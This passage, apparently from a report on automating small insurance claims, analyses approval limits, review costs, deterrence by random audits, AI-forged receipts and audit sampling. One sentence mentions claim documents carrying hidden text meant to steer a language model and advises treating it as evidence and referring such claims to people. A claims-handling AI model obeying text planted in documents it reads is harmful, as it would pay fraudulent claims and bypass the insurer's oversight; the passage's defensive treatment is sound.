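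Some harms are hard to measure in money. A family that has lost a week's food may struggle to wait for $250, and an honest customer may find it humiliating to answer questions about fraud. These are reasons for a higher limit. A reason for a lower limit is that a handler who reads a $300 claim for a scorched wall might realise that the customer's heater is dangerous and phone to warn them, which software that only checks whether to pay would not do.

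### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The break-even rule is a version of an older result about when a machine should refuse to decide. Chow (1957), studying machines that read printed characters, gave separate weights to errors, refusals and correct readings. Chow's better-known 1970 rule compares the chance of an error with the penalty for refusing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out this rule for a choice between two answers. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a refusal, the machine should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%, and how far above doesn't affect the decision.

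In claims, the cost of an error depends on the size of the payment, so a $20 review is expensive relative to a $100 claim and cheap relative to a $2,000 one. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule in which the cost of refusing differs from case to case, which is what an insurer needs. Chow's basic rule treats the cost of refusing as known, whereas the break-even rule also allows for reviewers who miss errors. For the example insurer, a review pays for itself at these chances of overpayment:

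| Size of claim | Chance of overpayment at which a review breaks even |
|---|---|
| $50 | 89% |
| $100 | 44% |
| $200 | 22% |
| $500 | 8.9% |
| $1,000 | 4.4% |
| $1,480 | 3.0% |

With a 95% confidence threshold, an insurer would refer the $180 bicycle claim for review if confidence were 80%. Even if every error were an overpayment, the review would cost $20 and save only $16.20 on average, so on financial grounds alone the insurer should pay the claim without review.

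The break-even rule can give an odd result for very small claims. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves, for medical decisions and error-free reviewers, that no case is worth reviewing when the cost of review is above a certain level. The software then makes every decision, including the negative ones. An insurer whose software can approve claims but not refuse them can't do this. Under the break-even rule, it would pay a $15 claim it knew to be false, because a review costs $20. Claimants would soon learn to file such claims, so a claim that is almost certainly invalid should go to a person whatever its size.

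Chow's rule is optimal only if the true probabilities are known, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. When the estimates are wrong, separate thresholds for different classes can work better than a single one, according to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000). For example, an insurer whose model is overconfident about water damage could require higher confidence to approve those claims than to approve theft claims.

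A model may also be wrong because a claim is unlike anything in its training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes declining to make a prediction because a case is ambiguous from declining because it is new. A blurred receipt can make a claim ambiguous, whereas the first claim for a stolen delivery robot is new. A model might classify the robot as a bicycle with high confidence, so the insurer needs a check for unfamiliar claims as well as a confidence threshold.

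Selective classification systems answer only some cases. Researchers judge them by the share of cases they answer and their error rate on those cases, but neither figure depends on what happens to the cases they pass on. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras and colleagues, 2017) addressed this gap by introducing learning to defer, in which the decision to pass on a case depends on the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses as well as the model's confidence.

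For an insurer, d therefore varies from claim to claim. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of missed deductibles but only 10% of forged receipts. Two $450 claims each have a 10% chance of being overpaid by 75%, one because of a missed deductible and the other because of a forged receipt. Reviewing the first claim saves about $30 on average, while reviewing the second saves about $3. The software should refer the first claim to a reviewer and check the receipt in the second some other way, such as by asking the shop.

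Alves and colleagues limited how many cases each analyst can take, since a system that always chose the best decision-maker might send everything to one excellent analyst. One model estimates the chance of fraud, and another estimates each analyst's chance of being right. A third program then assigns the whole batch of cases without exceeding the analysts' limits. In tests with teams of nine analysts, this reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. However, the analysts were simulated, so the tests don't show that the system could predict real employees' mistakes. Collecting the data would also cost money, because people have to decide cases before a model can learn what mistakes they make. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes a method meant to reduce that expense.

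Most insurers will get much of the benefit from a simpler method, which is to rank claims by p × s × d × x and have staff review them from the top until they run out of time. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that people should review the cases closest to 50% if the number of reviews is fixed, every review is correct and all errors matter equally. Insurers should use a different ranking because their errors don't matter equally.

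### How an insurer arrives at a figure

Lemonade and Allianz do not explain how they set their systems' approval limits, and few insurers would know p, s and d well enough to rely on the formula alone. The easiest starting point is the limit the company already gives a new claims handler. If that is $500, managers have already accepted the risk of a $500 mistake by someone inexperienced. But they chose the figure for a person with a supervisor nearby, so it is weak evidence of how often software will be wrong on claims of that size.

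Past claim sizes can be used to estimate how much work a given limit would save. Allianz states that customers request no more than 500 Australian dollars in 95% of food-spoilage cases. With a limit at that amount, an insurer that received 10,000 such claims after a storm would review 500 because of their size, and raising the limit could spare it at most those 500 reviews. The 95% figure does not measure how many of the claims are wrong, so an insurer that chose its limit this way would not know how much it would lose.

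Different products need different limits because their errors differ. If a theft never happened, the insurer owes nothing and s is 100%. An overpaid vet's bill may include only one treatment that the policy excludes, which makes s lower. At a 4% error rate, the example insurer's break-even claim would be about $830 for theft and, if s is 30%, about $2,780 for vet's bills. Property damage and liability claims, which can take Lemonade longer to settle, are harder to judge from a few documents, so a lower limit would make sense for them even when the amounts are similar.

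Directors also have to decide how much error to tolerate, which companies call their risk appetite. In Deng's simulations, software could approve payments automatically only if the evidence showed that fraud among them was below a chosen level. Lowering that level from 2% to 0.1% reduced the share of decisions automated from 84.4% to zero for online payments, and from 81.3% to 3.4% for Bitcoin transfers. A company that announces a very low tolerance for error may unintentionally rule out automatic approval altogether.

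A trial period can supply the missing error rate. The insurer might let the software decide claims while handlers still approve each payment, compare their decisions, and then allow automatic approval up to $100, then $250 and finally $500. Such a decision can take a lot of evidence. In one of Deng's worked cases, auditors had checked 6,643 online payments and found 85 frauds (1.3%). Allowing for chance, the true rate could have been as high as 1.9%. This was below the tolerance of 2%, so the system was allowed to approve payments of that type. It approved 2,777 in the next period, of which 41 (1.5%) were fraudulent. If auditors had found the same 1.3% in only a few hundred payments, the true rate could have been above 2%, and the system would not have been allowed to approve any.

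*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes choosing the threshold on one set of cases and testing it on a separate, unused set. If no threshold meets the targets for errors, cost and workload, the system doesn't qualify to work alone. The company must not relax the targets after seeing the results, because the trial would then no longer test the system.

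### One limit or several?

Staff can remember a single fixed limit, auditors can check it, and it gives every customer the same treatment for a claim of the same size.

A fixed approval limit can send reviewers to the wrong claims. Suppose a $450 claim has a 12% chance of being overpaid and a $900 claim has a 3% chance, and that reviewing them would save an average of about $24 and $12 respectively. If a review costs $20, only the $450 claim is worth reviewing. A fixed limit of $500 would approve that claim automatically and refer the $900 claim to a reviewer.

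Limits that vary with the model's confidence fix this only if the model separates good claims from bad ones and its scores are well calibrated. When Deng replaced the fraud model with a simpler one under the same rules, the share of online payments that qualified for automation fell from 84.4% to 35.6%. An overconfident model would cause a worse problem, because its high scores would raise the limit on claims it had misclassified.

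A system that relies on confidence can also treat groups of customers unequally. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model skip its least confident cases usually improves average accuracy but can widen the gap between groups. An insurer might see fewer errors overall while its system keeps misreading receipts in one language. The risk is smaller if the model is equally accurate for each group before it skips any cases, so the insurer should check that first. It should check the reviewers too, because *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) warns that both people and models can be biased and that a referral system designed without regard to fairness may worsen existing bias.

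The customer's history is the most contentious basis for a limit. It contains useful information, and Lemonade shows its claims staff a customer's insurance history and risk indicators once a claim reaches them. It is reasonable to check someone who has submitted the same invoice twice. But a long list of claims may only mean that the customer lives where burglaries are common, and a limit that falls with each claim would penalise people for bad luck and perhaps for being poor.

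Claims history also depends on how closely the insurer has checked past claims. Suppose new and long-standing customers both overclaim on 3% of claims, and the insurer reviews every claim from new customers but only one in five from long-standing ones. If reviewers catch 60% of the overclaims in the claims they review, they will find overclaims in 1.8% of all new customers' claims and 0.36% of all long-standing customers' claims. New customers will look five times as risky, and the insurer will feel justified in continuing to review all their claims.

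Referring a claim to a reviewer has consequences for the customer even when the reviewer is fair. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter said of American health insurers that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Sutter works for a company that manages billing for hospitals and doctors, which have an interest in the dispute, but her point applies to any insurer that lets software approve claims but lets only staff refuse them. Only customers whose claims are referred to staff then risk a wrongful refusal.

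The most defensible arrangement is a fixed limit for each product, enforced by the payment service. The system can refer claims below the limit to a person when its confidence is low, but high confidence never lets it approve a claim above the limit. This gives up some savings on large, straightforward claims, but the limit doesn't depend on the model's confidence being accurate. When considering a customer's history, the insurer should use specific facts the customer could dispute, such as a duplicate invoice or a proven fraud, and leave out the number of past claims. It should also review some claims at random from every group, because otherwise it can't tell whether its trust in some customers is justified.

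## How claimants and fraudsters respond to the limit

An approval limit can change what people claim, even if the insurer never publishes it. A customer who is paid instantly for a $480 claim but waits two days for payment on a $520 claim can guess roughly where the limit is and tell other people.

The simplest response is to keep an inflated claim below the limit. A tenant who wants to say the $280 bicycle was worth $700 can say $580 instead. After the $100 deductible, the claim is for $480 rather than $600, and no employee sees it.

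A customer can also split one loss into several claims. Suppose a burglar takes a bicycle and a laptop worth $500 each. A single claim for both comes to $900 after the $100 deductible and goes to a reviewer. If the customer instead reports two thefts a month apart, the software can approve each $400 claim on its own. The payment service adds up payments only within a claim, so it does not detect the split. The deductible discourages splitting, because the customer pays it twice and receives $800 instead of $900. Splitting therefore appeals mostly to people who expect a reviewer to refuse or reduce the claim.

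Finally, anyone whose false claim has been approved can file it again with small changes. *The White Lie Effect*, a press release from the British insurer Admiral, lists a fraud in which somebody edited a photograph of a damaged car to show a different number plate and used it to claim twice.

Some customers who claim just below the limit are honest. A customer owed $520 may ask for $495 to get the money today, which costs them $25 and saves the insurer a $20 review.

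### Testing for bunching

If customers respond to the limit, claims should pile up just below it and thin out just above it. Economists call this bunching. The insurer can look for bunching by counting claims on both sides of the limit before and after introducing the limit. The numbers below are invented for the example insurer.

| Payment due on the claim as filed | Year before the limit | Year after |
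|---|---|---|
| $450 to $500 | 4,800 | 6,000 |
| $500.01 to $550 | 4,400 | 3,800 |

Chance alone would rarely move these counts by more than about 200, so it is unlikely to explain the 1,200 extra claims below the limit. Up to 600 of them may be claims that would otherwise have been slightly above the limit. The rest may be small losses that customers inflated or large ones that they split into several claims.

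The insurer should compare the number of claims just below the limit with the number from a year before the limit applied, because claims cluster at some amounts anyway. Many products cost $499, and people like round numbers. The insurer should also count claims in a range far from the limit, such as $250 to $300, to allow for growth in the business. To find people who split one loss into two claims, it can count the customers who file two claims within a month.

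Because bunching doesn't show how many of the extra claims are dishonest, people need to review a random sample of claims between $450 and $500 and compare its error rate with that of claims between $350 and $400.

Tax economists make the same comparison around income thresholds, but outsiders can't make it for Lemonade or Allianz because the companies' accounts of their systems don't include the number of claims of each size. The public evidence that fast payment attracts fraud is much less direct.

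Habertürk's *Yapay zeka ile sigorta dolandırıcılığı*, a Turkish news article, reports that fraudsters often use AI-made photographs of broken car windows because insurers settle small damage quickly from photographs. Its source is the head of FraudFlow, a company that sells fraud detection. FraudFlow had found 39 suspicious files with AI-manipulated images, worth about 6.5 million lira in total. The average of roughly 167,000 lira per file, or a few thousand dollars, is high for a broken car window.

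British insurers detected 93,900 fraudulent claims in 2025, averaging £14,300, according to Association of British Insurers figures in LBC's *Insurance fraudsters ‘eyeing bigger payouts with average bogus claim at £14,300’*. The most common type was exaggerated loss, with 26,900 cases. The average is far above any small-claim limit, but insurers investigate large claims more closely, so it is poor evidence of how large most fraudulent claims are.

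Travel insurance claims are closer to the small claims discussed here. Detected fraud cases rose 85% to 4,500, while their total value rose only 16% to £8.6 million, so the average fell from about £3,000 to £1,900. Travellers may be filing more small false claims, or insurers may have become better at finding them.

### What the theory of costly checks implies

Economists have long studied what contract to write when only one side knows the size of a loss and the other must pay to find out. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, assumed that a check always reveals the truth, that people lie whenever it benefits them, and that both sides agree in advance which reports will lead to a check. Under these assumptions, all payments made without a check must be equal, because claimants would otherwise report whichever unchecked loss paid the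 most. In Townsend's best contract, the insurer pays nothing on losses below a threshold, which works as a deductible, and checks and pays losses above it.

This resembles an approval limit, since only larger claims are checked, but it treats small claims in the opposite way. If Townsend's assumptions held at the example insurer and the software's own checks were useless, every customer would claim $500, including those who had lost nothing. The average payment of $200 suggests this doesn't happen. Automatic approval depends on the honesty of most customers and on the software stopping some of the dishonest ones.

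The cost of checking also affects how much insurance is worth selling. In one of Townsend's examples, a check costs a fixed share of the payment. When that share is zero, the customer buys full cover and the insurer checks every loss. As the share approaches 100%, the amount of insurance falls to zero. A $20 review costs 20% of a $100 payment, so an insurer with many doubtful small claims might do better to raise the deductible and lower the premium than to keep adjusting its approval limit.

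Townsend also found that the insurer could do better by checking at random. In an example with one small and one large possible loss, a person who falsely reports the large loss and is checked ends up with nothing. This threat lets the insurer check somewhat fewer than all the large claims and still keep everyone honest. The saving leaves at least one side better off and neither worse off. With a severe enough penalty, the insurer could check almost nobody, but real insurers can't impose unlimited penalties.

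Random checks change the conclusion for small claims, because an insurer can pay most of them unchecked as long as every claimant faces some risk of a check. Later theory supports random checks under much more general conditions, and implies that the insurer should reward claimants who are checked and found truthful. Fagart and Picard (1999) derived such a contract in *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing*, for customers whose dislike of a given risk doesn't depend on their wealth. Claims paid without a check carry an additional deductible, which disappears only for extremely large losses. For example, the tenant might receive $170 without a check and $180 after one. Customers would probably find this confusing, but a small bonus for the inconvenience of a check has much the same effect.

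After a storm, an insurer may have enough staff to check only a fixed number of claims. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) analyses a similar problem, in which everyone wants as much as possible but only some people can be checked. The best scheme in the paper combines a cutoff with targeted random checks and adjusts what people receive so that no one gains by lying. For the example insurer, this is a reason to concentrate random checks just below the limit, where a false claim gains most.

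### How many checks deter a false claim?

Suppose a claimant gains $150 by inflating a claim but loses $2,000 if caught, through a cancelled policy, dearer insurance and perhaps a fine. If q is the chance of getting caught, cheating loses money on average when

q × $2,000 > (1 − q) × $150

This is true when q is above 150 ÷ 2,150, or about 7%. Since a check catches only 60% of inflated claims, the insurer must check about 12% of all claims.

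Auditing 1% of claims gives a cheat only a 0.6% chance of getting caught. Cheating then gains about $137 on average, and the penalty would have to be nearly $25,000 to cancel this out. Someone who inflated ten claims would have a 94% chance of getting away with all of them. A 1% audit may still help estimate the error rate, but it won't deter anyone who knows the odds and cares only about money.

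Larger false claims need more checks, assuming the same $2,000 penalty:

| Gain from the false claim | Chance of getting caught that cancels the gain | Share of claims to check |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2.4% | 4% |
| $150 | 7.0% | 12% |
| $300 | 13.0% | 22% |
| $450 | 18.4% | 31% |

Reviewing 12% of the example insurer's claims would take about 14,000 reviews a year and cost $280,000. The reviews would directly stop only about $38,000 of the $540,000 in overpayments, so to break even they would also have to deter about $260,000 of deliberate inflation, nearly half of all the overpaid money. That would be difficult because many overpayments are mistakes by the software, which penalties can't deter. The case for reviews is stronger if cheating would otherwise grow.

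The $2,000 penalty may also be unrealistic. Aviva (2026), another British insurer, reports rejecting entire home claims that it found to be exaggerated. If that were the only penalty, a tenant who added $150 to a genuine $180 claim would risk just the $180. The insurer would have to catch 45% of inflated claims, which means checking 76% of all claims.

When the proof of fraud isn't definitive, insurers often pay the undisputed amount and refuse only the inflated part, according to *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), guidance from the American law firm Debevoise. This protects customers from losing money over a misunderstanding, and insurers from disputes and regulatory scrutiny. But a claimant who expects this treatment has nothing to lose by inflating a claim.

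These calculations also assume that claimants know the odds of being caught. Most claimants probably don't, and their guesses may be too high. Verisk, a data company that sells fraud detection, commissioned a survey of 1,000 American consumers for its *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026). Only 21% thought insurers were "very likely" to detect edits to a real photograph, but many of the others may still put the chance above 7%. An insurer that announced a 1% audit could therefore weaken deterrence by showing customers that their guesses were too high. Organised fraudsters, however, can learn the odds by filing many small claims and counting how many go through.

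Many people don't appear to weigh gains against penalties. In a survey reported by Admiral without a sample size, 13% of people admitted inflating a claim, and 27% did not realise that doing things like this was illegal. Only 19% said legal consequences would discourage them most. A plain warning on the claim form could therefore prevent some exaggeration at almost no cost. Lemonade tries to discourage exaggeration by asking customers to choose a charity for it to support. It believes they are less inclined to embellish claims when doing so might hurt that charity, but does not present this as a measured result.

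### AI-generated photographs and receipts

Forging evidence for a small claim used to be hardly worth the trouble, since few people would spend an afternoon making a convincing receipt to gain $150. AI image generators remove most of that work. Gaweda, van Es and colleagues (2025) warn in *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud*, an analysis from the actuarial consultancy Milliman, that claims apps make fake images easy to submit and that even highly trained experts struggle to identify them.

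Fraudsters can also generate a set of documents that agree with each other. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Gen AI Fuels Insurance Fraud Arms Race* describes claims with matching damage photographs, repair invoices and contractors' assessments. This is a problem for software that checks a claim by comparing its documents, because forged documents may be more consistent than a genuine customer's.

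It is much harder to establish how common such claims are. The most direct evidence comes from insurers' fraud investigations, but it is mostly descriptive. Aviva reports a growing number of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents in 2025, particularly in motor insurance, but gives no count. It detected £233 million of suspected claims fraud across all its brands that year, but that figure includes every kind of fraud.

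Admiral detected £86.8 million of fraudulent claims in 2025, up 71% on the year before, and attributes the rise partly to better detection. It doesn't give the share involving AI. Its examples include a designer watch that an AI filter made to look damaged, luggage photographs copied from the internet, and damage added in ordinary editing software. Admiral describes many of the manipulated images as amateurish, which is only somewhat reassuring because insurers are most likely to catch amateurish fakes.

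TechRadar's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'* reports that one in five fake claims had AI-fabricated evidence. It attributes this to an analysis by the insurer Zurich and Quantexa, a supplier of Zurich's fraud software, but doesn't explain how they identified the AI-made evidence or which claims they counted. Zurich's British business found 4,359 fraudulent claims worth £109.3 million, an average of about £25,000, so the one-in-five figure may not apply to claims of a few hundred pounds.

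The nearest figure for AI-made receipts concerns employees' expenses. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, cites a September 2025 report by the software vendor AppZen that about 14% of fraudulent expense claims used them. If the same share held for insurance fraud, and 2% of insurance claims were fraudulent, AI-made receipts would appear in about 0.3% of all claims.

Verisk also surveyed 300 American claims professionals at manager level or above, and 99% said they had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents. This doesn't show how common such documents are, because someone who had seen only one in their career would also answer yes. Two-thirds believed that this kind of fraud often or very often goes undetected, but that was only their impression. Only 32% felt very confident of identifying deepfakes, compared with 58% for edits to real images.

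A widely repeated estimate puts AI-enhanced insurance fraud in the United States at more than 80,000 cases in 2025, up from fewer than 20,000 in 2022. Insurance Thought Leadership attributes the estimate to the reinsurer Gen Re but does not explain how it was calculated, so it is a weak basis for setting a limit.

Together, these sources show that fraudsters use AI-made evidence and that its use is probably growing, but not how often it appears in small claims. The insurer can still work out how much its defences depend on spotting fakes. If a check caught only 10% of well-made forgeries instead of 60%, the insurer would have to check about 70% of claims to deter a $150 fraud.

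Submitted documents can also contain text meant to steer a language model. An insurer should therefore treat everything in them as evidence, never as instructions, and should refer any claim where it finds such text to a human reviewer.

### Random checks and their cost

To keep random checks unpredictable, the payment service should select claims only after customers have filed them, with higher odds for claims near the limit. The kind of check matters as much as the number of checks. An employee who looks again at a convincing fake receipt may not detect it, but a call to the shop could expose it. A live video of a damaged item is also better evidence than another photograph.

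At the example insurer's 3% error rate, the software would not have overpaid about 13,500 of the 14,000 customers selected for review each year. These customers would wait longer for their money, and if reviewers wrongly refused 1% of them, 135 people would lose money they were owed. Paying each of the 13,500 a $5 bonus for the delay would cost about $68,000. The insurer could avoid the delay by paying first and checking later, but it would then have to recover any overpayments it found.

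AI detectors look like a cheaper alternative, but most of the customers they flag may be honest. Suppose 2% of the 120,000 claims contain forged evidence, and a detector catches 80% of forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of genuine claims. It would flag 1,920 forged claims and 5,880 genuine ones, so three in four flagged customers would be honest. In Verisk's consumer survey, 36% said a top concern was having a legitimate claim denied because documents were wrongly flagged. Insurers should therefore refer flagged claims and never refuse them automatically.

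### Links between claims and limits per person

Comparing claims catches some frauds that look legitimate individually. Zurich uses software that identifies the people, addresses, businesses and solicitors connected with a claim and shows handlers any related claims or warnings. A clean rating speeds up payment, so honest customers can also benefit. Celent, a research and advisory firm, reports that the system identified £4 million of additional fraud in its first nine weeks, but the figure comes from an award case study, not an independent test.

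For small claims, an insurer can start by looking for photographs and bank accounts that appear in more than one claim. Image matching will catch someone who reuses a photograph but not someone who generates a new one for each claim. Bank accounts are harder to replace, because the fraudster needs somewhere to receive the money. Honest claims can also have details in common. Students share addresses, and neighbours may hire the same roofer after a storm, so a shared detail alone is a poor reason to refuse a claim.

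Limiting the total amount approved automatically per household in a given period makes it less profitable to split or repeat claims. Suppose the example insurer automatically approves no more than $1,000 per household in a year. Someone filing a false $450 claim every month could collect $900 before the third claim went to a human reviewer. Without this limit, they could collect $5,400 in a year.

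The limit burdens unlucky customers who claim often, such as the owner of a chronically ill dog. The insurer can reduce this burden by applying the same limit to everyone, treating a referral as routine rather than as a sign of fraud, and restarting the count once a reviewer has found the claims valid. It also needs to check for linked identities, since a fraudster with ten identities would otherwise get ten allowances.

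### Secret and varying limits

Keeping the limit secret costs the insurer nothing and may delay the bunching of claims just below it, but a fixed limit doesn't stay secret for long. A fraudster can find it by filing a few claims of different sizes and seeing which ones the insurer pays at once.

A varying limit is harder to exploit. If the payment service drew a new limit between $300 and $500 for each claim, a $350 claim would have a 25% chance of referral and a $450 claim a 75% chance. This is equivalent to checking claims at random, with larger claims checked more often. But 75% is far more than the 31% needed to deter a $450 fraud in the earlier example, so the insurer would pay for many unnecessary reviews. A fixed limit with random checks below it, at rates the insurer chooses, provides the same uncertainty at a lower cost.

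Either method makes some customers wait while others with identical losses get paid at once. Customers are more likely to accept this if they know that the insurer selects some claims at random and that selection is not an accusation. The checks also deter fraud only if people know about them. The insurer should therefore announce the random checks and keep only the choice of claims unpredictable.

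## How errors are measured by sampling and audit

Customers rarely report being paid too much, so complaints are a poor guide to how often an insurer overpays. Suppose the example insurer makes 1,200 underpayments a year as well as its 3,600 overpayments, and that 30% of underpaid customers complain but only 1% of overpaid customers report the mistake. The insurer then hears about 360 underpayments and 36 overpayments. Underpayments make up about 90% of the errors it hears about but only 25% of the errors it makes. If overpayments doubled, reports of errors would rise by only 9%. If a software update raised every payout, complaints would fall, and a manager could mistake that for better accuracy.

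Overpayments don't show up in the accounts either, because the amount paid matches the amount the system approved. To learn its error rate, the insurer has to decide some of the claims again.

### How an audit finds the right answer

The audit starts with a complete list of the claims the system approved automatically, and a random number generator picks the sample. The claims department shouldn't choose or replace files. If a file is incomplete or a customer doesn't answer questions, swapping it for an easier claim will probably make the error rate look too low.

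The auditor then decides each claim without seeing the system's payment, explanation or confidence level, because someone who reads "$280, confidence 97%" will tend to look for reasons why $280 is right. For the bicycle claim, the auditor should work through the policy and the receipt and write down $180 before comparing it with the system's $280.

The auditor can also look for evidence the software never had, such as the shop's own record of the sale. This matters when the receipt is a good forgery, because the software may have decided correctly on the documents it had, but the insurer still paid money it didn't owe. The insurer should count this as an overpayment when it measures its losses. If it also wants to improve the software, it should record that nothing in the documents indicated a problem.

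When the auditor and the system disagree, the auditor may be wrong. A second auditor can decide the claim without seeing either answer, and a senior handler can settle it if the second auditor arrives at a third figure. If the insurer rechecks only the disagreements, it will correct the auditor's false alarms but never find the overpayments the auditor missed, so it should also recheck a random share of the claims on which the two agreed.

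Some claims will remain unclear after an audit. If auditors find 9 overpayments in 300 claims and can't decide another 6, the error rate in the sample is between 3% and 5%. The insurer should report both figures, and it should write its rules for unclear claims before anyone sees the results.

### What 300 audited claims can show

If an audit of 300 random claims finds no errors, it shows with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 claims would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of claims audited gives the approximate upper limit at this confidence level, so 1,000 audits without an error would put the rate below about 0.3%.

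If the auditors find 9 errors, the best estimate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4% to 5.6%. Properly calculated, such intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. For the example insurer, this means roughly 1,700 to 6,700 overpaid claims a year. At $150 each, the loss could be anywhere from about $250,000 to $1 million.

Auditing more claims narrows the interval, but halving its width takes about four times as many audits. With 36 errors in 1,200 claims, the estimate is still 3%, and the interval shrinks to about 2.1% to 4.1%. A random sample of 300 claims gives almost the same precision whether the insurer paid 120,000 claims or 12 million.

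A real sample of about this size comes from Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. KGOU's *Oklahoma reports one of the nation’s lowest Medicaid payment error rates* (2026) says that auditors in a federal measurement found one error in 288 claims Oklahoma had paid directly. If these were a simple random sample, the share of such claims with errors could be from about 0.01% to 1.9%. The state's official error rate was 0.15%, against a national average of 6.12%. Oklahoma probably has a low rate, but one error is very weak evidence for a figure as exact as 0.15%.

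### Correcting for what auditors miss

These intervals allow for chance in choosing the sample, but not for auditors' mistakes. If auditors find only 60% of overpayments, like the example insurer's reviewers, a true error rate of 3% will appear as 1.8%. Dividing the observed rate by the share found corrects for this (1.8% ÷ 0.6 = 3%), and the limits of the interval can be corrected the same way. The corrected upper limit is about 1.7% when auditors find no errors in 300 claims, and the corrected interval is about 2.3% to 9.4% when they find 9.

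Auditors can also mark correct payments as wrong. Let d be the share of overpayments that they find and f the share of correct payments that they wrongly mark as overpaid. Then

true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

With d at 60% and f at 1%, a true rate of 3% appears as 2.77%, because 1.8% comes from real overpayments and 0.97% from false alarms. The formula gives (2.77% − 1%) ÷ (60% − 1%) = 3%. An insurer that forgot to correct for false alarms and divided 2.77% by 0.6 would get 4.6%.

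The share of errors that auditors catch, d, is harder to estimate. One way is to add claims with known errors to the auditors' work without telling them. If they find 60 of 100 planted errors, d is probably between 50% and 70%, so an observed error rate of 1.8% could correspond to a true rate of 2.6% to 3.6%, before allowing for sampling error. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, which is easy for a missing deductible but hard for the kind of forgery that no one has yet detected.

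Another way is to have two auditors decide the same 1,000 claims independently. Suppose each finds 18 overpayments and 11 of them are on both lists, so the two find 25 between them. Each auditor found 11 of the other's 18, or 61%, so the true total is probably about 18 ÷ 0.61, or 29. This estimate is too low if both auditors tend to miss the same errors, as they would with convincing forgeries.

### Random, stratified and targeted samples

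A simple random sample gives every claim the same chance of an audit. This design is the easiest to explain, but it gives little information about small groups of claims. In an earlier example, the system overpaid 10% of the 6,000 claims between $450 and $500 and 2.6% of the other 114,000. A simple random sample of 300 claims would include only about 15 from the $450 to $500 group.

A stratified sample divides the claims into groups and samples each one separately. For example, an insurer might audit 150 larger claims and 150 of the rest, and find 15 errors in the first group and 4 in the second, or error rates of 10% and 2.7%. If larger claims are 5% of the total, the estimated overall rate is 5% × 10% + 95% × 2.7%, or about 3%. Dividing all 19 errors by 300 would give 6.3%, more than twice the weighted estimate. The equal split also makes the margin of error for the overall rate about a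 quarter wider than in a simple random sample of 300, because fewer audits go to the group with most of the claims.

A targeted sample consists of the claims that look most likely to be wrong, such as those that only just passed the confidence threshold. If the insurer audits the 300 most suspicious claims and finds 60 overpayments, it has found far more than the 9 it could expect from a random sample of the same size, and it may recover more money. But nobody has checked the other 119,700 claims. Their error rate could be 0% or 5%, and the insurer can't tell which from the 60 errors. Targeting also misses errors in claims that the risk score rates as safe, including those that an overconfident model approved with 99% confidence.

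An insurer can audit larger claims more often and still estimate the total number of overpayments, as long as every claim has some known chance of selection. Suppose it gives each of the 6,000 larger claims a 10% chance and each of the others a 0.5% chance, which makes about 1,170 audits. Each overpayment found among the larger claims then represents 10, and each one found among the others represents 200. If auditors find 60 and 15 respectively, the estimated total is 600 + 3,000 = 3,600 overpayments.

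### Monetary unit sampling

Auditors of company accounts often care more about how much money is wrong than about how many entries are, so they can give larger entries a better chance of selection. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that choosing accounts in proportion to their reported dollar value is common in financial auditing. In monetary unit sampling, the auditor selects individual dollars and checks the whole claim each one belongs to. A $400 claim is therefore twice as likely to be selected as a $200 claim.

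The example insurer paid $24 million. Suppose it can tolerate $1.2 million of overpayments, or 5% of that total, and wants 95% confidence that the true amount is lower.

1. The auditor works out how many dollars to select. If claims with nothing owed made up 5% of the money, the chance that 60 selections would miss all of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So if the auditor expects no errors, 60 selections are enough.
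2. Dividing $24 million by 60 gives a sampling interval of $400,000. The auditor picks a random starting point within the first interval, such as dollar 137,250.
3. The auditor lists all the payments with a running total and selects the claim containing dollar 137,250, then the one containing dollar 537,250, and so on in steps of 400,000.
4. For each selected claim, the auditor decides afresh what the policy owed and records the overpaid share. If the system paid $280 on a claim worth $180, that share is 36%.
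5. The auditor calculates an upper limit for the total overpayment. With no errors it is 3 × $400,000 = $1.2 million, where 3 is the standard factor for 95% confidence. The first error adds 1.75 × its overpaid share × $400,000. The 36% error would add about $250,000 and raise the limit to $1.45 million.

In the last case the insurer fails its own test, because it can no longer rule out total overpayments above $1.2 million. The example insurer would usually fail, although its overpayments are $540,000, or 2.25% of the money paid, which is less than half of what it can tolerate. Even if nothing was owed on any overpaid claim, so that the errors were in as few claims as possible, the chance of finding no errors in 60 selections would be 0.9775⁶⁰, or 26%. The insurer does owe part of the money on many of these claims, so claims with errors account for about 3% of the money paid. This lowers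 the chance to 16%, which means the plan would reject an acceptable year about five times in six.

An insurer that expects errors needs a larger sample. Allowing up to five completely overpaid claims takes about 210 selections. If such claims account for 2.25% of the money, the example insurer would pass about two-thirds of the time. With 400 selections, it could allow up to 12 such claims and would pass about 88% of the time.

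Monetary unit sampling is most useful when a few entries are very large. One wrong entry of $2 million in a company's ledger can matter more than thousands of small ones, and a simple random sample would probably miss it. Monetary unit sampling with an interval of $400,000 is certain to select it. The example insurer has no such entries, because its largest automatic payment is $500, only two and a half times the average. A simple random sample of its claims would work nearly as well and would also give the error rate directly.

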